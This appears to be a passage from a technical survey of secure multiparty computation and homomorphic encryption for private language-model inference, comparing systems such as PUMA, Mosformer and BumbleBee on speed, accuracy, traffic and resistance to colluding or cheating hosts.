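On film reviews, the changed BERT-base was 5.3 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9%. On GLUE, a collection of shorter language tasks, it was 2.2 times as fast, and its average score fell from 82.8 to 80.3. Retraining without distillation gave an average of only 60.9. The losses varied by task, and on a sentence-similarity test the score fell from 89.1 to 80.3.

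Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*. They retrained a small model that decides which language model should answer a prompt, using a milder replacement for softmax that sets negative scores to zero instead of squaring them.

All these results are for models that classify or compare texts. A model that answers any question would need distillation on much broader data, and an error in one generated token affects all later ones. Someone would also have to pay for the retraining and persuade the hosts to load the new weights. This is a considerable drawback in collaborative inference, where people want to use a particular open model.

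### Keeping extreme values out of the way

Zhao and Fang leave the weights unchanged and make the inputs to the non-linear steps more predictable. In Llama-2-7B, most numbers entering a normalisation lie close together, but a few are far larger. These outliers occur mainly at the first appearance of certain tokens, such as the start marker, a full stop or a line break. Because the hosts can't see which numbers are outliers, they have to run enough updates for the worst case in every computation.

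Zhao and Fang's method, SOAL, puts the tokens that cause outliers in front of every prompt (eight tokens for Llama-2-7B). The outliers then occur at these positions instead of in the user's text. The added tokens are always the same, so their keys and values can be computed once and stored in the KV cache. Finding the tokens takes a few minutes per model.

This makes three steps cheaper:

- For normalisation, the hosts multiply by a constant chosen for each layer, which brings the input near 1. A cubic polynomial then gives such a good first guess that two Newton updates are enough instead of 11.
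- For softmax, they take the largest of only four scores: those for the start marker, the first token and the last two tokens. This is the true maximum over 90% of the time and usually close to it otherwise. Any number near the maximum serves equally well. The search takes two levels of comparisons for any length of prompt, or 16 rounds by the count above instead of 72.
- For the exponential, they split the exponent into a whole part and a fraction. A small lookup table handles the whole part. For the fraction, each host raises 2 to the power of its own share, and one multiplication combines the results, because 2^(u+v) = 2ᵘ · 2ᵛ.

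The next table gives the times for a 512-token pass of Llama-2-7B. The last row is the total minus the three steps above it.

| Operation | CrypTen | SOAL |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 200.0 s | 26.6 s |
| SiLU | 87.3 s | 37.1 s |
| RMSNorm | 27.9 s | 14.9 s |
| Everything else | 113.8 s | 115.0 s |
| Total | 429.0 s | 193.6 s |

Perplexity rose only from 5.55 to 5.58 on WikiText-2, and scores on five multiple-choice tests changed by less than one percentage point. The gain is smaller than MPCFormer's on film reviews, but it requires no retraining. But the shortcuts rely on patterns that Zhao and Fang observed in sample texts. If an unusual prompt produced an outlier elsewhere, the hosts would compute a wrong result without detecting the error.

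### What changes when the weights are public

All the language-model measurements so far come from systems that also hide the weights, so every multiplication by a weight needed a Beaver triple. The savings from letting every host know the weights therefore have to be estimated from these measurements.

*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) argues that making some of the weights public typically doesn't speed up inference, because the non-linear steps remain even though multiplying by public weights takes almost no time. The BERT-base figures support this. The matrix multiplications took 7.5 of 59 seconds, including attention products, which stay secret, so public weights could have saved at most 13%.

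The argument is much weaker when the non-linear steps are faster. In Zhao and Fang's tests, everything other than softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm took 27% of the time on CrypTen but 59% with SOAL. Most of that time goes to matrix multiplication. Public weights wouldn't remove all of it, because each host would still multiply its shares by the weights, and the hosts would still exchange messages to compute the attention products.

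Short inputs would benefit more. With secret weights, the hosts have to exchange a masked copy of every weight, whether they process one token or 512. For about 6.7 billion weights of 8 bytes each, every host sends 54 GB per pass, unless the hosts store the masked weights and reuse them. This fits the times on CrypTen, where a prompt eight times as long took only 2.5 times as long to process. A straight line through the two measurements suggests that about 130 of the 170 seconds for 64 tokens didn't depend on the length of the prompt. Much of that time probably came from the secret weights.

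The saving should be largest in decoding, where each pass handles a single token. Yan and colleagues measured the traffic of OPT-6.7B, another open model, as it processed 512 input tokens and generated 16. Linear layers accounted for 60% of the traffic and non-linear layers for 31%. With public weights, most of the linear-layer traffic would disappear.

However, making the weights public only reduces the total number of rounds from about 210 to 206. A Llama-type layer needs about four rounds for its multiplications by secret weights, because the hosts can process the queries, keys and values together. Hosts with low bandwidth would benefit from having far less data to send, but hosts far apart would wait almost as long as before.

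The nearest published test of this setting is the drug model from *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction*. The model is small and averages under 10 milliseconds per prediction over large batches. This shows that the arithmetic with public weights works as expected on graphics cards, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would generate tokens one at a time.

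Public weights also slightly reduce the overhead of Zhao and Fang's method. The tokens it adds to the prompt are the same for everyone, so every host can compute their keys and values without protection. The hosts can also multiply a hidden query by one of these public keys without exchanging messages. The scaling constants for each layer can be public too.

### Memory, and who holds the second share

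Groups of two need twice the memory for weights, so BLOOM at 16 bits per parameter would take 704 GB across all hosts instead of 352 GB. The KV cache grows more because each host stores its share of every key and value as a 64-bit number instead of a 16-bit one. The 9.6 GB cache for 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3 would become about 38 GB on each side, or 77 GB in total.

The client could hold one of the two shares itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on two strangers not to collude. Yan and colleagues mention this option for users with enough computing power. It makes sense when a company wants to keep its weights secret, because the client can't download the model. When the weights are public, the client would have to load every layer and do as much arithmetic as the host, and a client capable of that could run the model alone, faster and with perfect privacy. In that case,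 the second share has to go to another host.

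## PUMA: three hosts, and what happens when they cheat or collude

In CrypTen, every multiplication of two hidden numbers uses up a Beaver triple, which a trusted dealer must supply. Having a third host run the same layers removes the need for triples. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) used three hosts to run LLaMA-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. To their knowledge, nobody had run a model of that size under MPC before. They assume that the hosts are honest-but-curious and that no two of them collude.

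### Each host holds two of the three shares

The client uses replicated secret sharing to split each number x into three random-looking shares, x₀, x₁ and x₂, that add up to x. Host 0 receives x₀ and x₁, host 1 receives x₁ and x₂, and host 2 receives x₂ and x₀. Each host lacks one share, and the two it holds reveal nothing about x.

The product (x₀ + x₁ + x₂)(y₀ + y₁ + y₂) has nine terms. For each term, at least one host holds both factors, so the hosts can divide the terms among themselves. Host i computes

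zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ + xᵢ₊₁yᵢ + xᵢyᵢ₊₁

where the index after 2 is 0. The three results add up to xy. Each host then adds a random mask to its result and sends it to one neighbour, so that every host again holds two shares. The table shows this for 7 × 5, with numbers that wrap around at 256.

| Value | Host 0 | Host 1 | Host 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of x = 7 | 200, 100 | 100, 219 | 219, 200 |
| Shares of y = 5 | 30, 150 | 150, 81 | 81, 30 |
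| Own part of the product | 88 | 142 | 61 |
| Mask | 50 | 90 | 116 |
| Masked part | 138 | 232 | 177 |
| New shares | 138, 232 | 232, 177 | 177, 138 |

The masked parts add up to 547, which is 35 after wrapping around. The masks add up to zero, and after an initial setup the hosts can produce them without exchanging messages. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-host framework for simpler neural networks, uses the usual setup. Each host draws one random seed and sends it to a neighbour, so exactly two hosts know each seed. Each host then expands its two seeds into long streams of random numbers and uses the difference between the streams as its mask. The three differences always cancel out.

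A multiplication therefore takes one round, in which each host sends one number. For matrices, each host sends one number per entry of the result, whereas CrypTen's hosts exchange masked copies of both input matrices. When the weights are secret, masked copies of all of them would come to about 54 GB per host for a model of this size, but PUMA's hosts sent 1.8 GB to process an eight-token prompt.

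### GELU in four pieces

Only the middle range of GELU needs a real approximation, so PUMA uses four pieces:

| Input | Approximation of GELU(x) |
|---|---|
| x < −4 | 0 |
| −4 ≤ x < −1.95 | −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 |
| −1.95 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 |
| x > 3 | x |

The hosts can't see x, so they don't know which piece applies and have to compute all of them. They compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3 at the same time, which gives hidden bits that are 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others. They compute x², x³, x⁴ and x⁶ in three rounds and combine these powers with the public coefficients locally. They then multiply each piece by its hidden bit and add up the results.

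The average error is below 0.002. The error is largest at x = 3, where the last two pieces meet and the polynomial gives 3.016 instead of 2.996. CrypTen's power series is far less accurate at this point. Dong, Lu and colleagues fitted similar polynomials with different coefficients for LLaMA, which uses SiLU.

### Softmax and layer norm

PUMA computes exponentials by repeated squaring, as CrypTen does, but first handles the inputs on which this method fails. The hosts subtract from every score the largest score and a further 0.000001, so that all inputs are negative. They then compare each input with −14 and set the exponential to zero if the input is lower. This loses nothing, because e⁻¹⁴ is smaller than the smallest positive number that PUMA's format, with 18 binary digits after the point, can represent. A score 520 below the maximum now gets a weight of zero instead of an enormous one.

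With the range limited this way, five squarings are enough instead of eight, though the result is less accurate. For e⁻², five squarings give 0.127 and eight give 0.134, while the true value is 0.135. The hosts then compute one reciprocal for each row of scores and multiply the whole row by it, which takes much less work than dividing each score separately.

Layer norm works much the same way. For each token, the hosts compute one inverse square root directly, instead of a square root followed by a reciprocal, and multiply all the token's numbers by it.

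### Accuracy without retraining

PUMA needs no retraining. Dong, Lu and colleagues ran three BERT-type models on three GLUE tasks, and every score was within 0.011 of the unprotected model's. On WikiText-103, the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model stayed at 16.284, and that of GPT-2 Large rose from 10.142 to 10.161. There is less evidence for LLaMA-7B. On one question, about the largest animal, PUMA's output matched the unprotected model's for more than 20 tokens.

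They also tested how much it matters to compute layer norm faithfully. MPCFormer's cost measurements replaced it with batch normalisation, which rescales activations by fixed averages from training and is much easier to compute on shares. When Dong, Lu and colleagues made the same replacement in an unprotected BERT-base without retraining it, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing. PUMA, which keeps layer norm, scored 0.613.

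### Five minutes, 200 seconds or 164 seconds per token

The figure of five minutes per token comes from the PUMA paper's title and abstract. The measured times are shorter, but they are for very short prompts. The tests ran on three cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads, 1 TB of memory and no graphics card. Das and colleagues give the bandwidth as 20 Gbit/s, and the round-trip time was 0.1 milliseconds.

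| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens generated | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122.0 s | 0.91 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 200.5 s | 1.79 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 364.5 s | 3.86 GB |

Each additional prompt token took about 20 seconds. At that rate, the first token of the answer would take five minutes for a prompt of about 13 tokens. Das and colleagues instead subtract the second row from the third, which gives 164 seconds and 2.1 GB for one further token. They describe these as the per-token figures without prefill.

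Judging by the traffic, the hosts probably kept no KV cache and processed the whole text again for the second token. The second pass sent more data than the first, which processed eight tokens. With a cache, it would have processed only one new token and sent much less. The first two rows imply about 0.22 GB per token processed, so a pass over all nine tokens should send 2.0 GB, which is close to the 2.1 GB measured. With a cache, each further token might take between 20 and 60 seconds on the same machines, although two measurements are a weak basis for this estimate.

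Nearly all of the 200 seconds must be spent on computation, because sending 1.8 GB takes less than a second at 20 Gbit/s and several thousand rounds take less than a second at 0.1 milliseconds each. Graphics cards could speed up the computation. CrypTen processed 64 tokens of a similar model in 170 seconds on two graphics cards.

Hosts far apart would also have to wait for the rounds of communication. Dong, Lu and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, but if PUMA needs about as many as CrypTen, the wait would again be almost four minutes per pass with a 70-millisecond round trip.

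On smaller models, the clearest comparison is with MPCFormer's software without its simplified functions, which Dong, Lu and colleagues ran on their own servers over a 5 Gbit/s network with a 1-millisecond round trip. PUMA took 33.9 seconds for 128 tokens on BERT-base, compared with 55.3 seconds for MPCFormer's software. On GPT-2 Large, PUMA took 54.2 seconds to read 32 tokens and generate one, compared with 129.1 seconds.

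### Public weights with three hosts

All these measurements are for secret weights. Making the weights public would save less traffic than it does with two hosts, because PUMA's hosts never send masked weights. For LLaMA-7B, the three hosts together send about 220 MB per token, of which about 33 MB is the results of multiplications by weights. Even those 33 MB would remain with public weights, because truncation with three hosts also takes a round of messages.

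Making the weights public would save more in memory and arithmetic. Each host stores two 8-byte shares of every secret weight, which takes 107 GB for LLaMA-7B, whereas the public weights take 13 GB. Each host also computes two matrix products to multiply by a secret matrix, but only one if the matrix is public.

The hosts could also skip the embedding step. In PUMA, the client sends each token's ID in hidden form, and the hosts compare it with every entry in the vocabulary. This requires so much communication that PUMA sent more data than MPCFormer for a 64-token prompt on the smallest GPT-2 model. If the embedding table is public, the client can look up the vectors itself, as it does in Petals.

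*SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reports a similar saving with two servers. It adds a small set of secret trained parameters to RoBERTa, a public language model. About 99% of the parameters stay public, so each server can do most of the matrix work alone. SHAFT, an earlier system with secret weights, took up to 1.6 times as long and sent up to 1.6 times as much data. Part of SPRINT's gain comes from more efficient non-linear steps, so the gain from public weights alone is smaller.

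Replicated sharing makes the cache of a long conversation much larger, because each host stores two 64-bit shares of every key and value. The 9.6 GB cache of a GPT-3-sized model would become 77 GB per host, or 230 GB in total.

### Later three-host systems

Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Mosformer* that PUMA and a successor, Ditto, both take around 20 seconds per token for the smallest GPT-2 model. Unlike PUMA, Ditto also needs retraining. Mosformer improves on both in two ways unrelated to cheating hosts.

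The first is to use shorter numbers. PUMA uses 64 bits throughout because products of large matrices could overflow a smaller format. The inputs to the non-linear steps stay within known limits, so Mosformer converts them to 16 or 32 bits and back. This cut running time by 30% and traffic by 25%.

The other improvement is to look up reciprocals in a table instead of computing them by Newton's method. A table for every 32-bit input would need over 4 billion entries, so the hosts first scale the hidden number by a power of a fixed base to bring it into a narrow range between some fraction and 1. A table for this range needs fewer than 4,096 entries. The same method works for inverse square roots.

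### Two colluding hosts are enough

Any two of the three hosts together hold all three shares, so they can add them up, recover the activation and search for the prompt as described earlier. CrypTen with three hosts is safer against collusion because all three would have to collude. Replicated sharing is even weaker than sharing between two hosts, since any of three pairs can recover the data instead of just one.

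Two colluding hosts can also follow the protocol exactly, store their shares and combine them months later. Neither the client nor the third host could detect this, so the protocol can't penalize it.

In an open network, the same person may run two hosts in a group. Suppose one operator runs a fraction f of all hosts and the client picks hosts at random. The operator then controls both hosts of a two-host group with probability f², and at least two hosts of a three-host group with probability 3f² − 2f³. A model split into consecutive parts needs several groups, and the operator can recover the prompt by controlling two hosts in any one of them. The table gives the probability of this for a model split among four groups.

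| Type of group | Hosts that must collude | Operator runs 10% of hosts | Operator runs 30% of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hosts, one share each | 2 of 2 | 3.9% | 31% |
| Three hosts, one share each | 3 of 3 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Three hosts, two shares each (PUMA) | 2 of 3 | 10.7% | 62% |
| Seven hosts, any four can recover the data | 4 of 7 | 1.1% | 42% |

These chances are for one conversation. A client that picks new hosts every time will eventually pick a bad group. If it always uses the same hosts, the risk doesn't grow, but an operator who controls that group can read every conversation. An operator can also raise f by registering more machines, which takes little effort in a network without identity checks.

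The client could choose hosts whose owners it knows, such as two universities and a friend. This is the best protection available to a single user, but it requires knowing who actually runs each machine, which a list of names can't prove. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem with commercial resellers of language models, whose customers can't verify which company's model they are using.

The client could also insist that separate companies run the hosts. Capano and colleagues point out that even a provider that keeps to its contracts can be broken into, and that an attacker who breaks into just one provider learns nothing from its shares. Companies also have a reputation to lose and can be sued, which makes it much more plausible that they won't collude. But the client then depends on a few commercial providers instead of volunteers.

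Dong, Lu and colleagues note that the client can be one of PUMA's three parties. This doesn't solve the problem either, because the other two would still hold all the shares between them.

Larger groups help if most hosts are honest. The last row of the table shows the benefit when an operator has 10% of the hosts, but it is much smaller at 30%. Seven hosts also need seven copies of the same layers and have to exchange more messages. Li, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*, reduced this traffic by hiding several numbers in one set of shares during the non-linear steps. Their system sent 3.6 to 6.1 times less data than the best earlier one and was 1.5 to 4.3 times as fast over a wide-area network. It is a general machine-learning framework, so these figures don't show how fast a language model would run.

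### What a cheating host can do

PUMA protects the prompt only if every host follows the protocol. When the hosts multiply 7 by 5, host 1 should send 232 to host 0. If it sends 242 instead and also uses that number itself, the shares are consistent but add up to 45 instead of 35. The honest hosts see only random-looking numbers and can't detect the change.

A host can exploit this without knowing the prompt. The model's last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A cheating host could add a large number to one token's hidden score, and the client would then pick that token. By repeating this at each step, the host could write the whole answer.

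A cheating host can also learn something about the hidden data. PUMA computes GELU in pieces, and only the third piece, which applies when x is between −1.95 and 3, uses x⁶. Suppose the host adds a huge error to x⁶. If x is in that range, the error ruins the answer. Otherwise, the hosts multiply the piece by a hidden zero, which removes the error. The host can then learn whether x is in the range by seeing whether the client complains or repeats its request.

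Each attempt reveals only one bit. But because the weights are public, a host that suspects a particular prompt can compute that prompt's activations and choose a number that would distinguish it from other prompts.

### How Mosformer detects cheating

Mosformer uses the same replicated shares as PUMA but assumes that one of the three hosts may be malicious. It protects against the attacks above by having the honest hosts abort the computation if a check fails.

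Each share is stored at two hosts. When a host needs the share it lacks, it can get a copy from each of the other two and compare them. At most one of them is cheating, so if a copy has been changed, the two won't match.

The hosts jointly create a random number α that none of them knows. For certain hidden values v, they also compute a hidden authentication tag α·v. To avoid detection, a host that adds an error e to v would also have to add α·e to the tag, which it can't do without knowing α. The hosts abort if the value and the tag don't match.

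Mosformer uses function secret sharing to compare numbers. One host prepares the keys and the other two use them. A cheating host could prepare faulty keys, so the other two first check that the keys describe a valid function. All three pairs of hosts take part in the comparison, and at least one pair is honest.

The comparison itself looks for the highest bit at which two numbers x and y differ. With the bits numbered from the right, the hosts compute for each bit i

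cᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ + 1 + (number of higher bits in which x and y differ)

If x is smaller than y, exactly one cᵢ is zero; otherwise none is. For 3 and 5, which are 0011 and 0101 in binary, the values from left to right are 1, 0, 3 and 3. For 7 and 5, they are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The keys let two hosts compute, in shared form, whether any value is zero.

A complete comparison takes 18 rounds for numbers of any length. Falcon, an earlier framework that also protects against a malicious host, needs 29 rounds for 32-bit numbers. CrypTen needs seven but offers no such protection.

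### How much the protection costs

Before Mosformer, security against a cheating host made inference much slower. Cheng and colleagues reported that Privformer, an earlier system built on Falcon, ran a basic transformer at about a fifth of Ditto's speed. Comparison operations took half of Privformer's time on a local network and over 80% on a wide-area network. Privformer also replaced softmax with a simpler function and required retraining.

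Mosformer ran 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as Privformer and Falcon and sent 1.8 to 4.3 times less data. On BERT and GPT-2, it was 1.2 to 9 times as fast as PUMA, Ditto and three two-party systems, which all assume honest-but-curious hosts. Accuracy fell by less than 2%.

This comparison doesn't show that protection against cheating adds no overhead, because it covers only the online phase. Mosformer prepares and checks its keys beforehand, whereas PUMA needs hardly any preparation. Mosformer also gains speed from shorter numbers and lookup tables, which an honest-but-curious system could use too. The base versions of BERT and GPT-2 have 110 and 117 million parameters, about a sixtieth of LLaMA-7B.

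Mosformer aborts when a host sends a wrong message, so a single host in an open network can stop any computation, and the client then has to start again with other hosts. Mosformer also offers no protection if two hosts collude, even if both otherwise follow the protocol.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a maliciously secure framework for larger groups. Its traffic for non-linear steps grows in proportion to the number of hosts, rather than with the square of that number as in earlier frameworks of this kind. The hosts use short zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a host knows a secret value without revealing it. The online phase takes a constant number of rounds, which matters most when the hosts are far apart.

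SMASH ran up to 18.9 times as fast as frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML and sent up to 103 times less data. These comparisons are with other general frameworks, so they don't show how much overhead SMASH adds over a protocol like PUMA.

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, only four protect against malicious parties, while 55 assume honest-but-curious ones.

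## BumbleBee: homomorphic encryption for the matrices, secret sharing for the rest

If the client holds one of the two shares, the hosts can't recover the prompt by colluding. With plain secret sharing, this arrangement makes little sense for an openly published model, because the client would have to multiply its own share by every weight. Homomorphic encryption lets the host do that multiplication too. In *BumbleBee*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the two techniques to run LLaMA-7B between a client and a single server. They assume that both are honest-but-curious and that the server wants to keep its weights secret.

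### Multiplying a share the host can't read

Suppose the hidden number is 7, the client's share is 200, the host's share is 63 and the weight is 3. Numbers again wrap around at 256. The client encrypts 200 with its own key and sends the ciphertext to the host. The host multiplies the ciphertext by 3, which gives an encryption of 600, or 88 after wrapping around. It then subtracts a random mask, say 50, and returns the result, which the client decrypts to 38. The host also multiplies its own share by 3 and adds the mask, which gives 239. The new shares, 38 and 239, add up to 277, or 21 after wrapping around.

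The host sees only a ciphertext, and the mask prevents the client from working out the weight. To multiply two hidden numbers, the parties use the same procedure for the products x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither can compute alone. They therefore don't need a dealer to supply Beaver triples.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than with secret sharing alone, because the encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds an efficient way to solve a mathematical problem called learning with errors.

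### Packing a matrix into polynomials

Encrypting every number separately would take far too much space. BumbleBee's ciphertexts each hold a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, and multiplying two polynomials also computes sums of products. For example, to multiply the vector (3, 4) by (5, 6), the client writes the first as 3 + 4X and the host writes the second in reverse as 6 + 5X. Their product is

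(3 + 4X)(6 + 5X) = 18 + 39X + 20X²

The middle coefficient, 39, is the result we want, 3·5 + 4·6. The other two aren't needed, but the host would still have to send them back because they are in the same ciphertext. For 16 tokens and a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the ciphertexts total about 25 MB. An earlier method reduces this to 2.9 MB by extracting the useful coefficients one by one, but the extraction can take longer than the multiplication.

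Lu and colleagues remove the unneeded coefficients in bulk instead. Suppose the host needs only the 5 and the 2 in 5 + 8X + 2X² + 9X³. The host can replace X with −X in the encrypted polynomial, which changes the signs of the odd terms. Adding the result to the original gives 10 + 4X², and halving that gives 5 + 2X². The host does the same with a second polynomial, shifts it by one place and adds it to the first, so that its useful coefficients fill the gaps. It can repeat the process to fill larger gaps.

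For 128 tokens and a 768 × 768 matrix, this cut the traffic from 30.2 MB to 5.0 MB. The multiplication took 0.51 seconds, compared with 7.07 seconds when the host picked out coefficients one by one.

### Softmax, GELU and layer norm

For the non-linear steps, the client and the host compute on their shares, much as two hosts do in CrypTen. They compare hidden numbers using oblivious transfer, in which one party offers several messages and the other receives exactly one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the rest.

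GELU uses nearly the same four pieces as in PUMA, with boundaries at −5, −1.97 and 3. Lu and colleagues made this faster in three ways:

- They ignore the last few binary digits when comparing x with a boundary. A number very close to −1.97 may end up in the wrong piece, but the two polynomials nearly agree there.
- They handle all three comparisons in a single oblivious transfer, which cut computation time by 35%.
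- They build the powers of x from squares where possible, because squaring a hidden number takes half the work of multiplying two different ones.

BumbleBee computed about a million GELUs in 3.95 seconds with 0.40 GB of communication on a 1 Gbit/s network. The protocol from BOLT, a client-and-server system that Pang, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, took 33.4 seconds and 3.85 GB.

BumbleBee computes softmax much as PUMA does, but with six squarings instead of five. Lu and colleagues argue that several earlier papers called softmax the bottleneck mainly because their software divided every score separately instead of computing one reciprocal per row. BumbleBee uses an existing protocol for the inverse square root in layer norm.

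None of this requires retraining. On three GLUE tasks and an image classification test, every score was within 0.008 of the unprotected model's.

### Eight minutes for one token

Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on two cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory but no graphics card. The machines were connected by a 1 Gbit/s network with a round-trip time of 0.5 milliseconds. Reading an eight-token prompt and generating one token took 478 seconds, or about 8 minutes. A version they posted in 2023 took 832 seconds and sent 6.82 GB. Most of the improvement came from the multiplications by weights, which fell from 747 to 316 seconds.

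| Operation | Time | Data sent, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 316 s | 1.20 GB |
| Products of activations in attention | 12 s | 0.78 GB |
| Non-linear steps | 46 s | 4.21 GB |
| Turning token IDs into vectors | 11 s | 0.08 GB |
| Not itemised | 92 s | none listed |
| Total | 478 s | 6.27 GB |

In CrypTen, the non-linear steps took most of the time. In BumbleBee, they account for two thirds of the traffic but only a tenth of the time, because multiplying matrices on ciphertexts is so slow.

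The next table compares three systems that Lu and colleagues ran on their own machines. The model was BERT-base with 128 tokens.

| System | Who computes | 1 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | Client and server | 8.89 min | 16.90 min | 59.6 GB |
| PUMA | Three hosts | 2.19 min | 4.55 min | 10.8 GB |
| BumbleBee | Client and server | 2.55 min | 4.86 min | 6.4 GB |

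BumbleBee was only 7% to 16% slower than PUMA, even though it doesn't assume that the hosts won't collude. The gap was wider on BERT-large, where BumbleBee took 54% longer on the faster network.

BumbleBee's speed advantage over BOLT is less certain than its traffic advantage. In runs on the same machine that *FuseFSS* describes as best-effort, BOLT took 295 to 354 seconds and BumbleBee took 290. BOLT again sent 58 GB, but *FuseFSS* could not measure BumbleBee's traffic.

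### Fewer conversions and fewer tokens

A hybrid has to switch between ciphertexts and shares many times in every layer, and each switch requires sending ciphertexts. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of switches with a system called BLB, which keeps the data encrypted through consecutive linear operations, such as multiplying by the weights to get queries and keys and then multiplying the queries by the keys. BLB sent 1/21 as much data as BOLT and half as much as BumbleBee. With graphics cards, it was 13 times as fast as BOLT and 1.8 times as fast as BumbleBee.

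*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an encryption scheme that works on complex numbers. Earlier hybrids used only the real part when switching to shares, but EncFormer puts a second set of data in the imaginary part, which halves the traffic at each switch. It also arranges the numbers in each ciphertext so that the next operation can use them without rearranging them. On BERT and GPT-2 models, it sent 2.6 times less data than BumbleBee during the MPC steps and was 2.1 times as fast on average. Compared with BLB, it sent 1.4 times less data and was 1.3 times as fast.

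These ratios reflect more than better protocols. Das and colleagues traced the reported gains of 62 systems and found that every headline speedup also involved another change, such as different hardware, a simpler model or a different way of measuring overhead.

*SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by discarding unimportant tokens. Earlier methods judge a token's importance by its softmax output, so they can only discard it after computing softmax. This delay hardly matters in ordinary inference, where 73% of the work comes after softmax, but it matters more under encryption, where only 34% does. SecDTD uses a score that doesn't depend on softmax, finds the median score without revealing any of the scores, and drops the half of the tokens below it.

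Always dropping half the tokens also protects the prompt, because a fixed threshold would leave a different number of tokens for each text, and that number could help identify the text.

SecDTD made BERT-base up to 4.47 times as fast without losing accuracy when tested in both BOLT and BumbleBee. All the tests used GLUE tasks, where the model reads the text once and gives one answer. In a long conversation, a token that seems unimportant now may matter for a later question.

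*SecMoE* (2026) adapts hybrid inference to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. On a small model with 128 experts, it took 3.68 minutes over a wide-area network and was 3.8 times as fast as BumbleBee.

### An encrypted KV cache

Most of these systems were built for a single pass over a text. BOLT, for example, fills each ciphertext with numbers from many tokens. During decoding there is only one new token at a time, so most of that space would be empty. BOLT also can't reuse earlier keys and values, so it must reprocess the whole text for every new token.

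*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, a system that solves both problems. It packs many tokens into a ciphertext during prefill and spreads a single token across a ciphertext during decoding. The host keeps the KV cache encrypted and adds new keys and values into unused space in existing ciphertexts.

The cache has to last for the whole conversation, so noise builds up in it. When the noise gets too high, the host masks the cached numbers and sends them to the client. The client decrypts them, re-encrypts them and sends them back, and the host removes the mask. This took less than 1% of the total time for sequences of up to 512 tokens.

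The table gives how long one of GPT-2 base's 12 layers takes to process a new token. The tests ran on a single 16-core workstation, so the times are a poor guide to network delay.

| Operation | 64 tokens of context | 512 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 6.9 s | 6.6 s |
| Products of activations in attention | 0.6 s | 56.7 s |
| Softmax, GELU and layer norm | 2.1 s | 2.3 s |
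| Total, CryptoGen | 9.6 s | 65.6 s |
| Total, BOLT | 11.9 s | 225.7 s |

A 12-layer model with about a sixtieth of LLaMA-7B's parameters takes almost two minutes to generate a new token with a short context and 13 minutes with a long one. CryptoGen's advantage over BOLT grows with the length of the text, but at 512 tokens, nearly all the running time goes to multiplying encrypted queries and attention weights by encrypted keys and values.

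### Marill: changing the model instead of the protocol

*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* describes Marill, a way of fine-tuning an open model so that less of it has to run under MPC. It is meant for a company that adapts an open model with private data and wants to keep the changes secret. It makes three changes:

- The company fine-tunes only the last layers. The client downloads the earlier ones, which are public, and runs them itself. If a quarter of the layers are secret, the work under MPC falls to a quarter.
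- Within the secret layers, the company leaves each public matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. Since W is public, only the multiplications by A and B are expensive. For a 3,200 × 3,200 matrix and thin matrices of width 64, this takes 25 times fewer multiplications of hidden numbers.
- The company merges several attention heads into one wider head. The number of parameters stays the same, but there are fewer scores and therefore fewer softmax computations.

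Together, these changes made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast and cut traffic by a factor of 2.4 to 6.9. The models typically kept over 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuned ones in coding, chat and translation.

The first two changes don't help when the whole model is public. If no layer is secret, the client runs every layer itself, which someone using collaborative inference can't do. Merging heads would still help, but like MPCFormer, it requires retraining.

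### A client on a home connection

BumbleBee's protocol suits a chain of hosts well in one respect. When a host finishes its layers, it passes its share to the next host while the client keeps its own, so even if all the hosts colluded, they would still lack the client's share.

However, the client has to take part in every layer at every host, so the computation stops if the client's laptop goes to sleep. Transferring 6.27 GB over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes about nine minutes. Roughly half of the data is uploaded, which alone takes over 20 minutes at 20 Mbit/s. In Petals, the client sends and receives only kilobytes per token.

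The client also needs a powerful machine. According to *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, the client in such protocols does almost as much work as the server, and orders of magnitude more than ordinary inference takes. The client in Lu and colleagues' test had enough memory to hold almost 20 copies of LLaMA-7B, so it could have run a public model itself.

Lu and colleagues mention that the client could hand its role to a second server. But then the prompt is safe only if the two servers don't collude, which is the assumption the hybrid was supposed to remove.

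### Letting the client compute the non-linear steps

Much of BumbleBee's work goes into hiding intermediate results from the client, which is necessary when the weights are secret. A client that saw the inputs and outputs of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for 4,096 tokens with linearly independent input vectors could calculate every weight. If the weights are public, the client can be allowed to see all intermediate results, since the activations come from its own prompt.

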